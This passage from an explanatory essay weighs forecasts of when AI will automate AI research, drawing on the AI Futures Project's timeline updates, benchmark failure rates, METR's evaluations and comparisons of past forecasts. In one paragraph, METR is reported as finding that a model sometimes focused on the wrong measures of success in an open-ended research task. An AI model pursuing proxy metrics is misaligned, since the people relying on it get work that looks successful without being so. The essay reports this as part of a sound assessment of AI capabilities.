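| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
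| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, because several use the same estimates of recent progress at Anthropic. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it thinks these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also has no firm explanation for why its August model was so far off.

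Earlier versions of the forecast treated reliability more explicitly, using the 80% time horizon to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. This is an AI that a company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

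Such a forecast depends heavily on its starting point. If the 80% horizon was 26.7 hours in September 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in late 2028. If it started at 12 minutes and grew at the same rate, it would reach a year in early 2031. The second calculation is probably too pessimistic, because an agent may not need a one-year horizon on messy real work to replace programmers. But even the first date is later than 2027, so the group's forecast holds only if progress speeds up further or a shorter horizon is enough.

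By August, the forecasters saw serious problems with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This measure still reflects reliability, because engineers gain less time when they have to correct an agent's mistakes. But it covers agents' work only while people are there to catch those mistakes, so an agent can double an engineer's speed and still ruin a project if left alone.

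### What do the two arguments leave out?

The sceptical argument is of little use for predicting timing unless it includes how fast the gap is closing. In BOBA-Bench's chains of 20 requests, the failure rate per request fell from about 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to about 3% for Opus 5.5. Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode in June 2026, and Cognition tested Opus 5.5 in October.

For an even chance of completing a long project of 200 such requests without a failure, an agent could fail only about 0.35% of them, so the failure rate would have to halve about three more times. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and later halvings may be harder, but even a gap that looks enormous on long projects may close within a few model generations. Agents could also manage with a higher failure rate if they repaired more of their own mistakes.

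The short-timeline argument depends on whether its measures include the hard parts of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the METR assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that the evidence for faster progress includes a doubling in the rate at which Anthropic's models gain ECI points. The ECI is built from benchmarks, so it can rise quickly while judgement improves slowly. In Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI, neither of the index's top two models met the standard for employees.

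Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the estimate is right, a 1.7-fold acceleration does not show that agents can do the remaining work. Under the simple bottleneck formula, fully automating 41% of the work would produce the same speed-up. Lifland and colleagues reply that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is much harder than making employees 1.7 times more productive, so AI must already be doing more than this calculation suggests. Still, a large speed-up is compatible with people doing an essential part of the work.

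METR is more cautious about the latest models than a 2027 date might suggest. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In its later evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement on tasks with a clear way to check the result. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. Both judgements concern current models, so they do not contradict a forecast for late 2027.

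### Whose forecasts have been right?

People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that whatever they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

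Sceptics cited one of those optimistic forecasts as a failure. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September of that year at the latest. AI was not writing 90% of code by then, but it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to be 32% at the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check automatically, so underestimating progress there is weaker evidence that people are underestimating progress on research judgement.

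The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Then in August 2026 the group underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. Its forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher has therefore moved by a year or more within a few months, and another large change in either direction would not be surprising.

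Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. This milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Todd's results are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but not a reason to replace them with 2027.

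OpenAI's plans are close to the short end of this range. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

### What would change each side's mind?

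Better testing from a specification alone, such as a mutation score on TestSuiteBench close to that of the reference suites, would be good evidence for short timelines. It would be better evidence if the researchers used new mutants, which developers could not have trained for. An 80% horizon of several hours on OpenAI's internal work would be stronger evidence still, because it would show reliability on tasks that nobody had designed as a benchmark. AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use would also be stronger evidence.

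The sceptics' case would become much stronger if agents approached perfect benchmark scores in 2027 but still failed at long projects without supervision. A clear test would be to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with the newest models and more research questions. If experts still rejected nearly all the papers for poor design, better coding would not have solved the problem. The sceptics' case would also be stronger if the speed-up at AI companies levelled off near its present value, as the bottleneck argument predicts will happen if people still do the slowest part of the work.

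The latest date in the AI Futures Project's table is mid-2028. If companies still need their human researchers well after that, the methods behind the forecast will have failed, unless a deliberate slowdown explains the delay.
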